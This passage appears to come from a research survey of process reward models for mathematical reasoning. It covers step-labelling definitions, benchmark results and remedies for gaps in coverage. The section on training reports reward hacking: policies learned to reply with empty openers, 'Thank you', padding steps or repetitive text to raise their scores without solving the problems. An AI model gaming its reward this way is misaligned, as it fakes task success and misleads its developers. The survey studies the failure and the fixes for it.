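| Model | Redundant steps | Circular reasoning | Claims that contradict known facts | Whole benchmark |
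|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 3.5% | 16.3% | 43.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 22.8% | 50.6% | 38.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 13.6% | 23.7% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as a judge | 53.3% | 57.3% | 69.0% | 60.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 judged a sample of only 394 cases and rejected about 17% of the correct steps, but its results show that a language model can detect redundancy and circular reasoning. People can too. Song and colleagues' volunteers scored 80.2 on redundancy and 81.7 on circular reasoning on the benchmark's overall score, where random guessing gives 50. The smaller Qwen PRM scored 49.0 and 55.1.

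A ninth category contains only correct solutions to the same problems, written by a different model. The smaller Qwen PRM scored 99.7 there. A PRM that accepted every step would do just as well, so this score doesn't show good coverage of unfamiliar methods.

PRMs do worst on redundant steps and on steps that return to an earlier line. Both kinds of step are usually true, so PRMs trained on correctness labels have learned to accept them. The disagreement over redundancy is partly about definitions, because PRM800K's labellers called redundant steps neutral. More labels of the same kind would not change this.

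Results from other subjects support the view that this blind spot depends on the kind of flaw rather than the subject. Song and colleagues built extra test sets from physics, chemistry and biology. The smaller Qwen PRM scored between 65.8 and 66.9 overall on these, close to its 65.5 on mathematics, and redundancy remained its weakest category in all three.

### Relabelling the same solutions

The best evidence on labels comes from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K after expanding its labels to three per step: whether the mathematics was right, whether the step was consistent with the question and earlier steps, and whether it was both free of errors and useful. Neutral steps passed the first two tests and failed the third. For steps that people had marked as wrong, a 32-billion-parameter language model determined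 which tests they failed. The researchers discarded any of these steps that the model rated as passing all three.

The paper's PRM first predicts whether a step has either kind of error, then uses those predictions to score the step. The table compares it with the Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K's original labels.

| *PRMBench* category | Original labels | Enriched labels |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 48.6 | 51.5 |
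| Circular reasoning | 47.8 | 61.3 |
| Overall | 58.3 | 65.0 |

Both PRMs drew their training data from the same collection of problems and solutions, so wider coverage cannot explain the gain. The overall score was within half a point of that of the released Qwen PRM, which was trained on a much larger dataset. But the redundancy score barely improved and stayed close to the level of random guessing.

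It is less clear which change helped. Pala and colleagues credit separating the error types, but when they merged the two types in a version trained on additional data, the overall score fell only from 67.7 to 67.3. Filtering out doubtful labels and treating neutral steps as unhelpful may have mattered more. The labelling model also added knowledge that the original labels lacked.

PRISM's results point the same way. Training on only the 12,000 pairs built from existing PRM800K labels raised the Qwen PRM's score for circular reasoning from 55.0 to 63.2. Adding the out-of-place steps raised it only to 66.0. PRM800K therefore already contained much of the information needed to spot circular reasoning, but the PRM had not learned to use it from the usual labels and loss. The average score for the four categories of factual and logical error was 71.0 both before and after PRISM's training, so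 the new loss and added examples did not fix every kind of mistake.

### Steps after the first error

It is often unclear what a correct step would be once a solution has gone wrong. Suppose that the algebra solution makes its usual mistake in line 3 and then recovers. Its later lines get different labels depending on what "correct" means:

| Line | Follows from the line before | True of the problem | No error so far |
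|---|---|---|---|
| 3: So 5x = 6x − 7 | No | No | No |
| 4: So x = 7 | Yes | No | No |
| 5: Wait, 2 times 7 is 14, so 5x = 6x − 14 | No | Yes | No |
| 6: So x = 14 | Yes | Yes | No |

The three definitions usually agree before the first error, but they conflict after it. The first is useful for checking individual deductions, the second for recognizing a recovery, and the third for certifying a whole proof.

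This ambiguity also affects the measured error rates. Song and colleagues give the example of a 16-step trigonometry solution that, from step 8, uses a formula for adding two sines when the problem needs their product. *PRMBench* labels every step from 8 to 15 as wrong, even though step 9 states the formula correctly and step 14 contains only the correct remark that this work does not help. Google's Gemini 2.0 Thinking marked steps 9 and 14 as correct, which counted as two mistakes. It also marked step 12 as correct, although that step contains a real miscalculation. Some of the false positives on this benchmark are therefore missed errors, and others result from a different definition of a wrong step.

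Labelling only up to the first error avoids the ambiguity, but it gives a PRM no training on the steps that follow. The PRM may score line 4 in isolation and approve x = 7, or it may treat everything after line 3 as wrong. Treating all later lines as wrong does little harm if the solution never recovers, but in a solution that does, it leads the PRM to reject lines 5 and 6, which correct the answer.

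The rule for combining scores can have the same effect. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution with the Qwen PRM by its lowest-scoring step, because that PRM is meant to find the first error. They point out that steps added after a wrong one then cannot influence the result. This protects against a misleading ending, but it also means that a genuine correction cannot raise the score. A solution that recovers gets the same score as one that stops at x = 7 if line 3 has the lowest score in both. When models routinely test ideas and abandon them, such a PRM may favour solutions with few visible false starts over solutions with right answers.

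More data would help only if the labels followed one definition. Existing methods label line 5 differently. Han and colleagues' method labels every step after a located error as wrong if the final answer is wrong, so it would label line 5 as wrong if the policy later made another error and did not reach 14. Rollout labeling would probably mark the line as correct, because most completions from that point would succeed. A PRM trained on both kinds of label would still learn an intermediate score, even with many examples of recovery.

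The PRM's design may also be part of the problem. Search with Gan and colleagues' PRM worked better with its separate repair estimates than without them, even though its human step labels stopped at the first error.

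## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores?

When developers train a policy to raise its step scores, the scores usually go up, but accuracy can rise, stall or collapse. The mistakes described so far came from solutions that researchers had collected or edited. In training, the policy writes new solutions after every update, and those updates reinforce whatever the PRM overrates. In several published runs with PRM scores as the only reward, the policy learned to write text that scored well but didn't solve the problems. Results have mostly been better when developers also checked some final answers.

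### How training finds the PRM's mistakes

Each round of reinforcement learning has four parts:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem.
2. The PRM scores their steps.
3. The algorithm makes text with above-average rewards more likely and other text less likely.
4. The changed policy writes the next batch, which usually resembles the PRM's training data a little less.

The training algorithm reinforces high-scoring solutions whether or not they deserve their scores, so solutions that the PRM overrates can take over the policy's output even if they start out too rare to affect a benchmark. Suppose the PRM overrates one kind of worthless solution, which the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts. Best-of-8 would include such a solution on fewer than 1% of problems. But if each update multiplies the odds of writing one by 1.5, these solutions make up about half of the policy's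 output after 17 updates.

Researchers call this over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it for reward models that predict which of two responses people prefer. Because human judgements would have cost too much, a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the preferences instead. The researchers trained other, mostly much smaller, reward models on these preferences and optimized policies against those models. The large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose at first and then fell, even as the other models' scores kept rising.

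They measured how far a policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities for what the new policy writes. (The coverage coefficients use the largest ratio instead.) If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward in reinforcement learning roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α sets the early gain and β the later loss. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.4 for β, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 and is back at its starting level at about 148.

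Training the reward model on more data led to higher true rewards and less over-optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. These reward models judged whole responses, so the formula may not hold for step scores. However, later experiments with PRMs have shown a similar rise and fall.

### Two runs with step scores as the only reward

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from the 2024 AIME contest. They ran the training with two different PRMs and gave no reward for right answers.

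| | Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a solution | Its last step's score | Its lowest step's score |
| Reward during training | Rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy during training | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate but flawed reasoning | One opening sentence |

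When trained to raise the Qwen PRM's scores, the policy answered every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This PRM is meant to find mistakes and the sentence contains none, so a high score is defensible. Under PRM800K's rules, a labeller would probably have called it neutral. The training failed because it rewarded an error-free reply as if it had solved the problem.

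The Skywork run is harder to interpret, because the policy still wrote full solutions. To find out what the PRM was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. They used problems from the 2025 contest, which were not part of the training. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for the untrained policy's solutions
- 0.641 for the trained policy's solutions
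- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 43% of that gain (0.169). Tiwari and colleagues attribute the removed part to style and the other 57% to content. The remaining gain is not evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero. The policy may have learned to write more elaborate derivations, and rewording would not remove that elaboration whether or not the derivations were sound.

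The 43% is also uncertain because the comparison didn't include reworded solutions from the untrained policy, which would show how much rewording alone lowers a score. That effect is probably small, since rewording lowered a larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average in the tests on fixed solutions.

These runs show how badly training on step scores can fail, but not how often it does. The policy was small, and the problems were far too hard for it. When almost no attempt succeeds, there is very little sound reasoning to reinforce, so even a more accurate PRM might have produced empty replies. There were only two PRMs, and each had its own rule for combining scores, so the rules may explain the different outcomes as much as the PRMs do. Most developers would also reward right answers when they have them. (In a separate test, Tiwari and colleagues showed that an automated search can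 find text that raises some PRMs' scores for flawed solutions.)

### Adding up the scores

In both of those runs, each solution had one combined score. Reinforcement learning more often adds up the rewards for individual steps, so a model can raise its total reward by adding extra steps.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that training on step scores can lower accuracy even when right answers are also rewarded. The study used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 24.9% of MATH test problems before training. Training on answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When the model got 5 points for a right answer and up to 1 point for each step, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

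The policy had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually some steps were a single word or an emoji. The PRM overrated some of these, and in one example it gave 0.93 to the single word "Solve". It gave only 0.12 and 0.13 to two later, equally empty steps, but even those scores added to the total. Under this scheme, a correct solution with five steps scored at 0.95 earns 5 + 4.75 = 9.75 points, while a worthless one with 100 steps scored at 0.13 earns 13. Better training-data coverage would not have solved this problem unless it had pushed the scores for empty steps almost to zero.

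Gao, Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so a step can lose points but never earn them. The second, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. Adding these differences cancels every score except the first step's, however many steps follow. With both remedies, the policy reached 31.4%, less than a point above training on answers alone. Two simpler remedies, a fixed penalty per step and an adjustment for length, were less reliable because they could still favour some kinds of padding in tests on artificially padded solutions.

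### Counting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one the worst step's score as credit, and gives later steps no credit. The table compares this with addition, where a step's credit is its own score plus those of all later steps. It uses the algebra problem from the earlier sections, with two opening remarks. The scores are invented, but Cheng and colleagues' PRM also gives negative scores to wrong steps.

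| Step | PRM score | Credit with addition | Credit with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need to find the numerator, x | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| An equation will help | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| So 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| So 5x = 6x − 7 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| So x = 7 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

With addition, training makes the two remarks more likely and the attempt at a solution less likely, including its correct first equation. Cheng and colleagues saw policies learn to discuss problems without solving them. With PURE, everything up to the mistake becomes less likely, and further remarks cannot raise the minimum. (The actual algorithm uses a smooth approximation of the minimum and compares each solution with others to the same problem.)

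They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The next table gives average accuracy with PURE. The last column is for runs that also rewarded correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

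| Policy | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with answer checks, and runs that used the PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. But these scores come from the best saved version in each run, and every run with the PRM alone eventually failed. The run that Cheng and colleagues describe failed at step 270. The PRM's reward rose while the number of right answers fell sharply, because the policy had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all.

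PURE removes the reward for adding steps but still rewards leaving out risky ones. In the algebra example, a solution that stopped after the two opening remarks would have a minimum of 0.8 instead of −0.7. The same incentive explains the empty replies in Tiwari and colleagues' run with the Qwen PRM. Cheng and colleagues blame the design of standard PRMs, which read from left to right and score each step without information about whether more steps will follow. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that other studies have also found both padding and extremely short solutions.

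How quickly a policy starts to exploit such a weakness also depends on how the PRM was trained. Reward hacking was slower, rarer and milder with Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM than with the one trained on human labels. Both PRMs were trained on the same solutions, so coverage cannot explain the difference.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. This should keep the policy's solutions closer to those the PRM can judge. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, however, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Gao, Xu and colleagues used a KL penalty, but their policy still learned to write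 empty steps.

One weakness of the penalty is that KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the move was useful. If the starting policy gives a certain empty reply once in 1,000 attempts, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. Best-of-N selection from about 2,700 solutions reaches the same divergence. A limit loose enough to allow that much selection would also allow the policy to collapse into always giving the empty reply.

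Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the limit should depend on the reward model's training data. In their mathematical model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is how widely the true rewards vary, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This share acts as a simple measure of coverage because it determines how much of the data helps with a new problem.

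Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing K further cannot raise this upper limit and risks over-optimization. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 13.3 if p is 1 and about 6.4 if p is 0.001. Losing 99.9% of the relevant data therefore roughly halves the useful KL divergence, but making up for the loss would take about 1,000 times as much data.

In their experiments, the best true reward did grow very slowly with the amount of data, roughly as the square root of log M, though log M often fit almost as well. They tested reward models trained on preferences and selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy without training a new one. The result for step scores in reinforcement learning is therefore still a conjecture.

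### Combining step scores with answer checks

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on summed step scores collapsed at step 25, with or without answer checks on about 800 of the 8,000 problems. Combined with PURE, the same checks kept training stable and gave the best benchmark average for all three policies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the improvement came from one set of contest problems, AMC 2023, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with either reward alone. The other two policies improved on most of the benchmarks.

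The balance between the two rewards still matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, long and very repetitive solutions had begun to pass the answer check, and the policy quickly learned to write more of them. The PRM did not detect the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it, and neither the minimum rule nor the answer checks closed this coverage gap.

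The simplest way to set the balance is a fixed weight. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* uses the formula

R = λ × R_process + (1 − λ) × R_outcome

to train a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compares weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for λ, and its process reward is the share of steps that match a reference solution. Suppose that one solution matches four of five steps but has the wrong answer, while another has the right answer but matches only one step. If λ is 0.9, the first earns 0.72 and the second 0.28. If λ is 0.1, they earn 0.08 and 0.92. The wrong answer earns more whenever λ is above 0.625.

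A fixed weight may also suit the start of training but not the end. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment in which a judge scored the individual turns of an AI agent that edits video. With a fixed weight on those scores, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off before it finished, compared with 0.3% when it was trained on outcomes alone. The judge was not necessarily wrong to reward inspecting the footage and reflecting on it, since both are useful, but the agent did too much of them.

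Lowering the process weight to zero during training largely fixed this. On three task types, the agent averaged 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 it reached with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth, Fine Cut, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone.

Other methods, including *VeriGate*, use a condition instead of a weight. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for programming tasks that makes the process reward depend on how the program runs. If only working programs qualify, a policy cannot get process reward for good-looking reasoning that leads to a broken program. But such a rule doesn't help on problems where every attempt fails. *VeriGate* relies on the PRM for those problems.

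The mathematics policies in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far the results apply to the largest models. A stronger policy solves more problems, which gives training more good solutions to reinforce, but it may also find subtler weaknesses in the PRM. DeepSeek worked with a much larger model and gave up on PRMs partly because of reward hacking.

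## How can coverage be widened, or its absence noticed?

On unfamiliar mathematics, PRMs find more errors when they write a critique before scoring each step or have access to similar labelled problems. Better-chosen training examples also help, but less. Comparing several models' answers or checking a formal proof needs no step labels. Calibration can show developers where scores are too high. Each remedy depends on something that a new problem may lack, such as a known answer or a faithful translation into formal language.

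### Choosing solutions that fool the PRM

A PRM learns most from labels on solutions it would have misjudged. Lightman and colleagues estimated that well-chosen solutions are worth about 2.6 times as many random ones. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem, then used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they kept, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, regardless of answer. Their large PRM supplied the labels.

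The advantage seemed to shrink when they kept 200 of the 1,000 solutions, probably because keeping that many left little room to choose. They also tried retraining the selector as labels accumulated, which should have exposed new mistakes each time. The process became unstable, they could not diagnose why, and the resulting PRMs were no better.

The test problems came from MATH, like the training problems, so the estimate shows faster learning on familiar material, not wider coverage. The method also uses only solutions the selector rates highly, so it reveals wrong steps that the selector accepts but seldom reveals correct steps that the selector rejects. The selector is likely to reject correct steps when a solution takes a valid but unfamiliar approach.

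Han and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training solutions and tested the resulting PRMs on harder problems. Three language models wrote solutions to 3,500 MATH questions. One training set contained the solutions the models had been least sure of as they wrote, and the other contained the solutions least similar to each other. Both sets had 40,000 examples, labelled by the same automatic method. The PRM trained on uncertain solutions did better on all four problem sets in *ProcessBench*, with an average F1 of 40.3, compared with 36.7 for the PRM trained on dissimilar solutions. Both scored far below the 56.5 of a PRM trained on PRM800K, which has human labels and over six times as many examples.

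### Training against a generator of errors

Selection can only find mistakes that the policy already makes. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a second model to invent new ones. Their method, APRM, gives this generator a correct step from a MATH solution and has it write a corrupted version. The PRM then judges the result, and both models receive rewards:

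| What happens | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it | +1 | −1 |
| The new step is wrong and the PRM rejects it | 0 | +1 |
| The new step is still correct and the PRM accepts it | −1 | +1 |
| The new step is still correct and the PRM rejects it | −1 | −1 |

The generator and the PRM train alternately, each for five updates while the other is frozen. Half of the PRM's examples are original correct steps. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect old mistakes. In a problem about rolling a die, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and later learned to take a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

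Juneja and colleagues used APRM to guide four language models through five sets of problems. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best rival PRM, which was trained on labels from a tree search, and a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from India's engineering entrance exam. The accuracies in their main table give smaller gains of 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. They also put APRM about 0.9 points below its rival on MATH and 5.2 points above it on OlympiadBench. Wider coverage should produce this pattern, though the size of the gain is uncertain.

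On SciBench, a set of college science problems, APRM beat the rival PRM by 1.2 to 1.7 points. With the smallest of the four language models, however, a prompting method that used no trained PRM scored 47.6%, compared with 43.2% for APRM. APRM's lead over the rival was larger when the PRMs provided training rewards. After reinforcement learning on MATH, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model solved 58.6% of JEEBench with APRM's rewards, 51.6% with the rival's and 48.2% with answer checks.

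The method needs no human step labels, but it needs a reference solution for every problem. A program decides whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference. A valid step that takes a different approach could fail this comparison, and the PRM would then learn to reject it.

Coverage is also limited to mistakes that the generator can write. The trained PRM repeatedly accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as one that used the alternating series test on a non-alternating series. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too weak to write such errors convincingly. Enlarging the generator did help more than enlarging the PRM. They prove that the game between the two models has an equilibrium, in which neither can improve against the other, but the PRM could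 still miss errors that the generator never produces.

### Updating the PRM along with the policy

In the failed training runs described in the previous section, the policy kept changing while the PRM stayed fixed. PRIME, a method by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), updates both. It uses the implicit PRM described earlier, which derives step rewards from outcome labels, so each new batch of solutions needs only an answer check:

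1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program checks their final answers.
3. The PRM trains on the results.
4. The policy trains on a combination of the PRM's step rewards and the answer reward.

This keeps the training data close to what the policy currently writes. If the policy began to answer every problem with "Thank you", the answer check would mark those replies wrong and the PRM would learn to score them lower, which a fixed PRM could not do.

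PRIME still needs problems with known answers, and checking those answers does not reveal when a right answer rests on bad reasoning. PRIME also does not guarantee accurate judgement of steps. Han and colleagues list EurusPRM-Stage2, a PRM released by the same project, with an average F1 of 31.3 on *ProcessBench* and only 20.9 on Omni-MATH. That test applied a fixed PRM to other models' solutions, so it does not measure the benefit of updating the PRM. But the scores suggest that step rewards of this kind are poor at finding errors outside the training run that produced them.

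### Looking up similar problems

Developers can also give a PRM more information when it scores a step. Zhu and colleagues' RetrievalPRM searches a collection of labelled solutions and adds the closest matches to the PRM's input. It first converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the questions nearest to the new one. It then searches the solutions to those questions for steps like the one under review. Searching in this order avoids matching a step about a prime p with a step about a probability p. Zhu and colleagues also instruct the PRM to ignore unhelpful examples.

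The researchers trained the PRM on PRM800K, with and without retrieval. The table gives F1 scores on *ProcessBench*.

| Problem set | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6 | 74.6 |
| MATH | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.8 | 60.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 50.9 | 57.3 |

In this more controlled comparison, the largest gain is on the easiest set. Zhu and colleagues write that their PRM's advantage grows with difficulty, which is true when they compare it with other groups' PRMs but not here. Coverage is a likely explanation. The PRM's training labels contained no GSM8K problems, but the collection it searched included Math-Shepherd, which has many, so retrieval filled the gap without retraining on the missing data.

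The gains on the olympiad sets are harder to explain this way, because the collection held no olympiad problems. Some olympiad problems may resemble MATH problems closely enough for the examples to help. Adding a third example slightly lowered the score, perhaps because later matches were less relevant. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is small and that similarly worded questions can need different mathematics. In a field with no labelled solutions, there would be nothing to retrieve.

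### Writing a critique before scoring

A standard PRM must judge a step in a single pass, however much checking the step needs. R-PRM, ThinkPRM and GenPRM instead write out an analysis before giving a verdict, and GenPRM can also run code to check a calculation. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that does not become another prime when its digits are reversed. The correct answer is 19, because reversing it gives 91, which is 7 × 13. The solution states that 19 is prime but never reverses it, and answers 23. Two standard PRMs scored the step that discusses 23 at 0.99 and 0.86, since everything it says about 23 is true. R-PRM's analysis covered the skipped case, and it scored the step at 0.05.

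She et al. trained R-PRM in two stages. They first had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write four critiques of each example they took from PRM800K, kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model to imitate them. They then trained the Qwen model to prefer its own critiques that reached the right verdict over those that didn't. To score a step, R-PRM writes ten critiques and averages the probabilities they give to "yes, the step is correct".

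The comparison with Zhang and colleagues' PRM800K model is unusually fair because both started from the same Qwen model and used human labels from the same source. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| R-PRM, first stage | 77.2 | 71.6 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 65.2 |
| R-PRM, both stages | 80.7 | 76.9 | 63.8 | 60.1 | 70.4 |
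| The Llama model as a judge | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |

Critiques improved the PRM on every dataset but left most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar problems in place. The drop from MATH to Omni-MATH was 18.3 points for the standard PRM and 16.8 for R-PRM. These scores support a weaker claim than the conclusion of She et al. that R-PRM learned a way of checking that does not depend on the dataset.

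R-PRM also became stricter. On OlympiadBench, it found the first error in about 162 more of the flawed solutions than the standard PRM did, but wrongly rejected about 66 more of the correct ones. Its F1 hardly depends on the cut-off, which is a practical advantage. The standard PRM's best cut-off changed on OlympiadBench, and a developer would need labelled olympiad problems to discover that.

### Do critiques draw on pretraining?

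R-PRM and the standard PRM share a starting model, so a difference in pretraining cannot explain R-PRM's lead. The critiques brought in knowledge from the larger Llama model, but R-PRM beat that model by 12 points, so it did more than copy. Most likely, writing a critique lets a PRM use more of what it learned about arithmetic and logic in pretraining. R-PRM's average F1 was already 52.6 with only 12,800 critiques, which fits this explanation.

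If that is right, critiques should help much less where the underlying model knows little. The available evidence comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), which tested a 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. ThinkPRM chose among 12 answers from a large Qwen model and was right 26.8% of the time, while a majority vote among the same answers was right 33.3% of the time. Also on GPQA, it scored a right solution above a wrong one 57% of the time, where chance gives 50%. ThinkPRM trailed the majority vote on MATH problems too, but by only 1.6 points.

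### Agreement among several models

Liu proposes replacing trained step-scorers with a vote among several models from different companies. Each model solves the problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the most common final answer wins. The method relies on independently trained models making different mistakes, so that their wrong answers are less likely to match than their right ones. A single model sampled many times tends to repeat its own mistake. Liu measured an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples from one model and 0.47 between models from different families.

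In the main test, each method chose among the same 12 solutions. The jury had four members, including the model that wrote the solutions.

| Method | MATH problems | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the 12 solutions | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen PRM, 7 billion parameters | 92.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen PRM, 72 billion parameters | 94.6% | 32.3% |
| ThinkPRM, 14 billion parameters | 93.6% | 26.8% |
| AceMath (an outcome reward model) | 95.6% | 30.3% |
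| Jury | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Best possible choice | 98.6% | 53.0% |

Every trained reward model did worse than a majority vote on GPQA, which is further evidence that training on mathematics carries over poorly to other sciences. The evidence for the jury is weaker, because its lead on GPQA over the majority vote and the larger Qwen PRM was not statistically significant. No method did well on GPQA, given that guessing among four options would score 25%.

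A jury fails when all its members share a misconception. Liu gives a formula for how often M models will agree on the same wrong answer:

sᴹ × ∏ [ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j) ], for j from 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most tempting wrong answer. The product is the chance that all the models are wrong. Suppose four models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 0.16% of problems, but with a correlation of 0.5 this rises to 7.0%. At that correlation, they all give the same wrong answer on 0.4% of problems if s is 0.5, and on 4.6% if s is 0.9. Liu measured this rate of shared wrong answers at 0.4% on the MATH problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per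 question.

Some of the shared errors on GPQA came from habits all the models had learned, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. A jury of models needs no step labels, but it depends on its members' pretraining and cannot detect a gap they all share. Because it compares only final answers, it also cannot identify which step is wrong, and it will accept a flawed solution that reaches the right answer.

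### Proof verifiers and formal checkers

A proof has no final answer to compare, so answer checks and juries of this kind do not apply. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a system from DeepSeek, uses a language model, the verifier, trained to read a whole proof, list its faults and grade it. A second check tests whether the listed faults are real, because the verifier could otherwise give a flawed proof the correct low grade while inventing its faults. The grades serve as rewards for a model that writes proofs. As that model improves and its proofs become harder to grade, DeepSeek runs the verifier many times on each new proof and uses the combined verdicts as new training labels.

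This lets the verifier's training data change with the policy, as in PRIME, but without needing known answers. The weakness is that the new labels come from repeated runs of one model. Repetition can remove occasional mistakes, but a faulty step that the verifier misses every time will enter the training data labelled as correct.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle avoid the coverage problem for the steps they check. The author writes each statement in a formal language, and a small program tests whether it follows from earlier statements by fixed rules. The program isn't trained on examples, so it checks an unusual proof as reliably as a common one. Given line 2 of the algebra problem, 5x = 2(3x − 7), it would reject any proof of 5x = 6x − 7.

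Someone still has to translate the problem and the solution, and the checker cannot detect a mistranslation. Suppose a translator misreads "7 less than 3 times the numerator" as 7 − 3x. The equation x/(7 − 3x) = 2/5 has the solution x = 14/11, and the checker will certify a valid proof of it, even though the problem describes a different equation. A translator could also correct a mistake without noticing, by writing 6x − 14 where the solution has 6x − 7, and the checker would then accept a step that is not in the original solution.

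When there is too much text for people to translate into formal statements, language models usually do it, so the translation also depends on training-data coverage. A failed check may mean that the step is wrong, or that it is correct but leaves out details the checker requires. In law or history, most steps have no formal version to check.

### Measuring how far to trust a score

When developers cannot fill a gap in coverage, they can try to detect it. One approach is calibration, which means adjusting scores until they match observed frequencies. If a PRM's score estimates the probability of success, about 70% of the prefixes it scores at 0.7 should lead to right answers.

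*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared several PRMs' scores with the rates at which models actually completed the solutions. The scores were consistently too high, especially for weaker models, because a PRM gives the same estimate whichever model will finish the solution. Further training brought the average error close to zero across models and datasets. Other calibration methods did poorly on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, which lay outside the data they had been fitted to, so corrections to PRM scores can also depend on data coverage.

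Two separate things can make such a score wrong on a new problem. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error accordingly. Let r be the PRM's score, q₁ the success rate of the model that completed the training solutions, and q₂ the success rate of the model now in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

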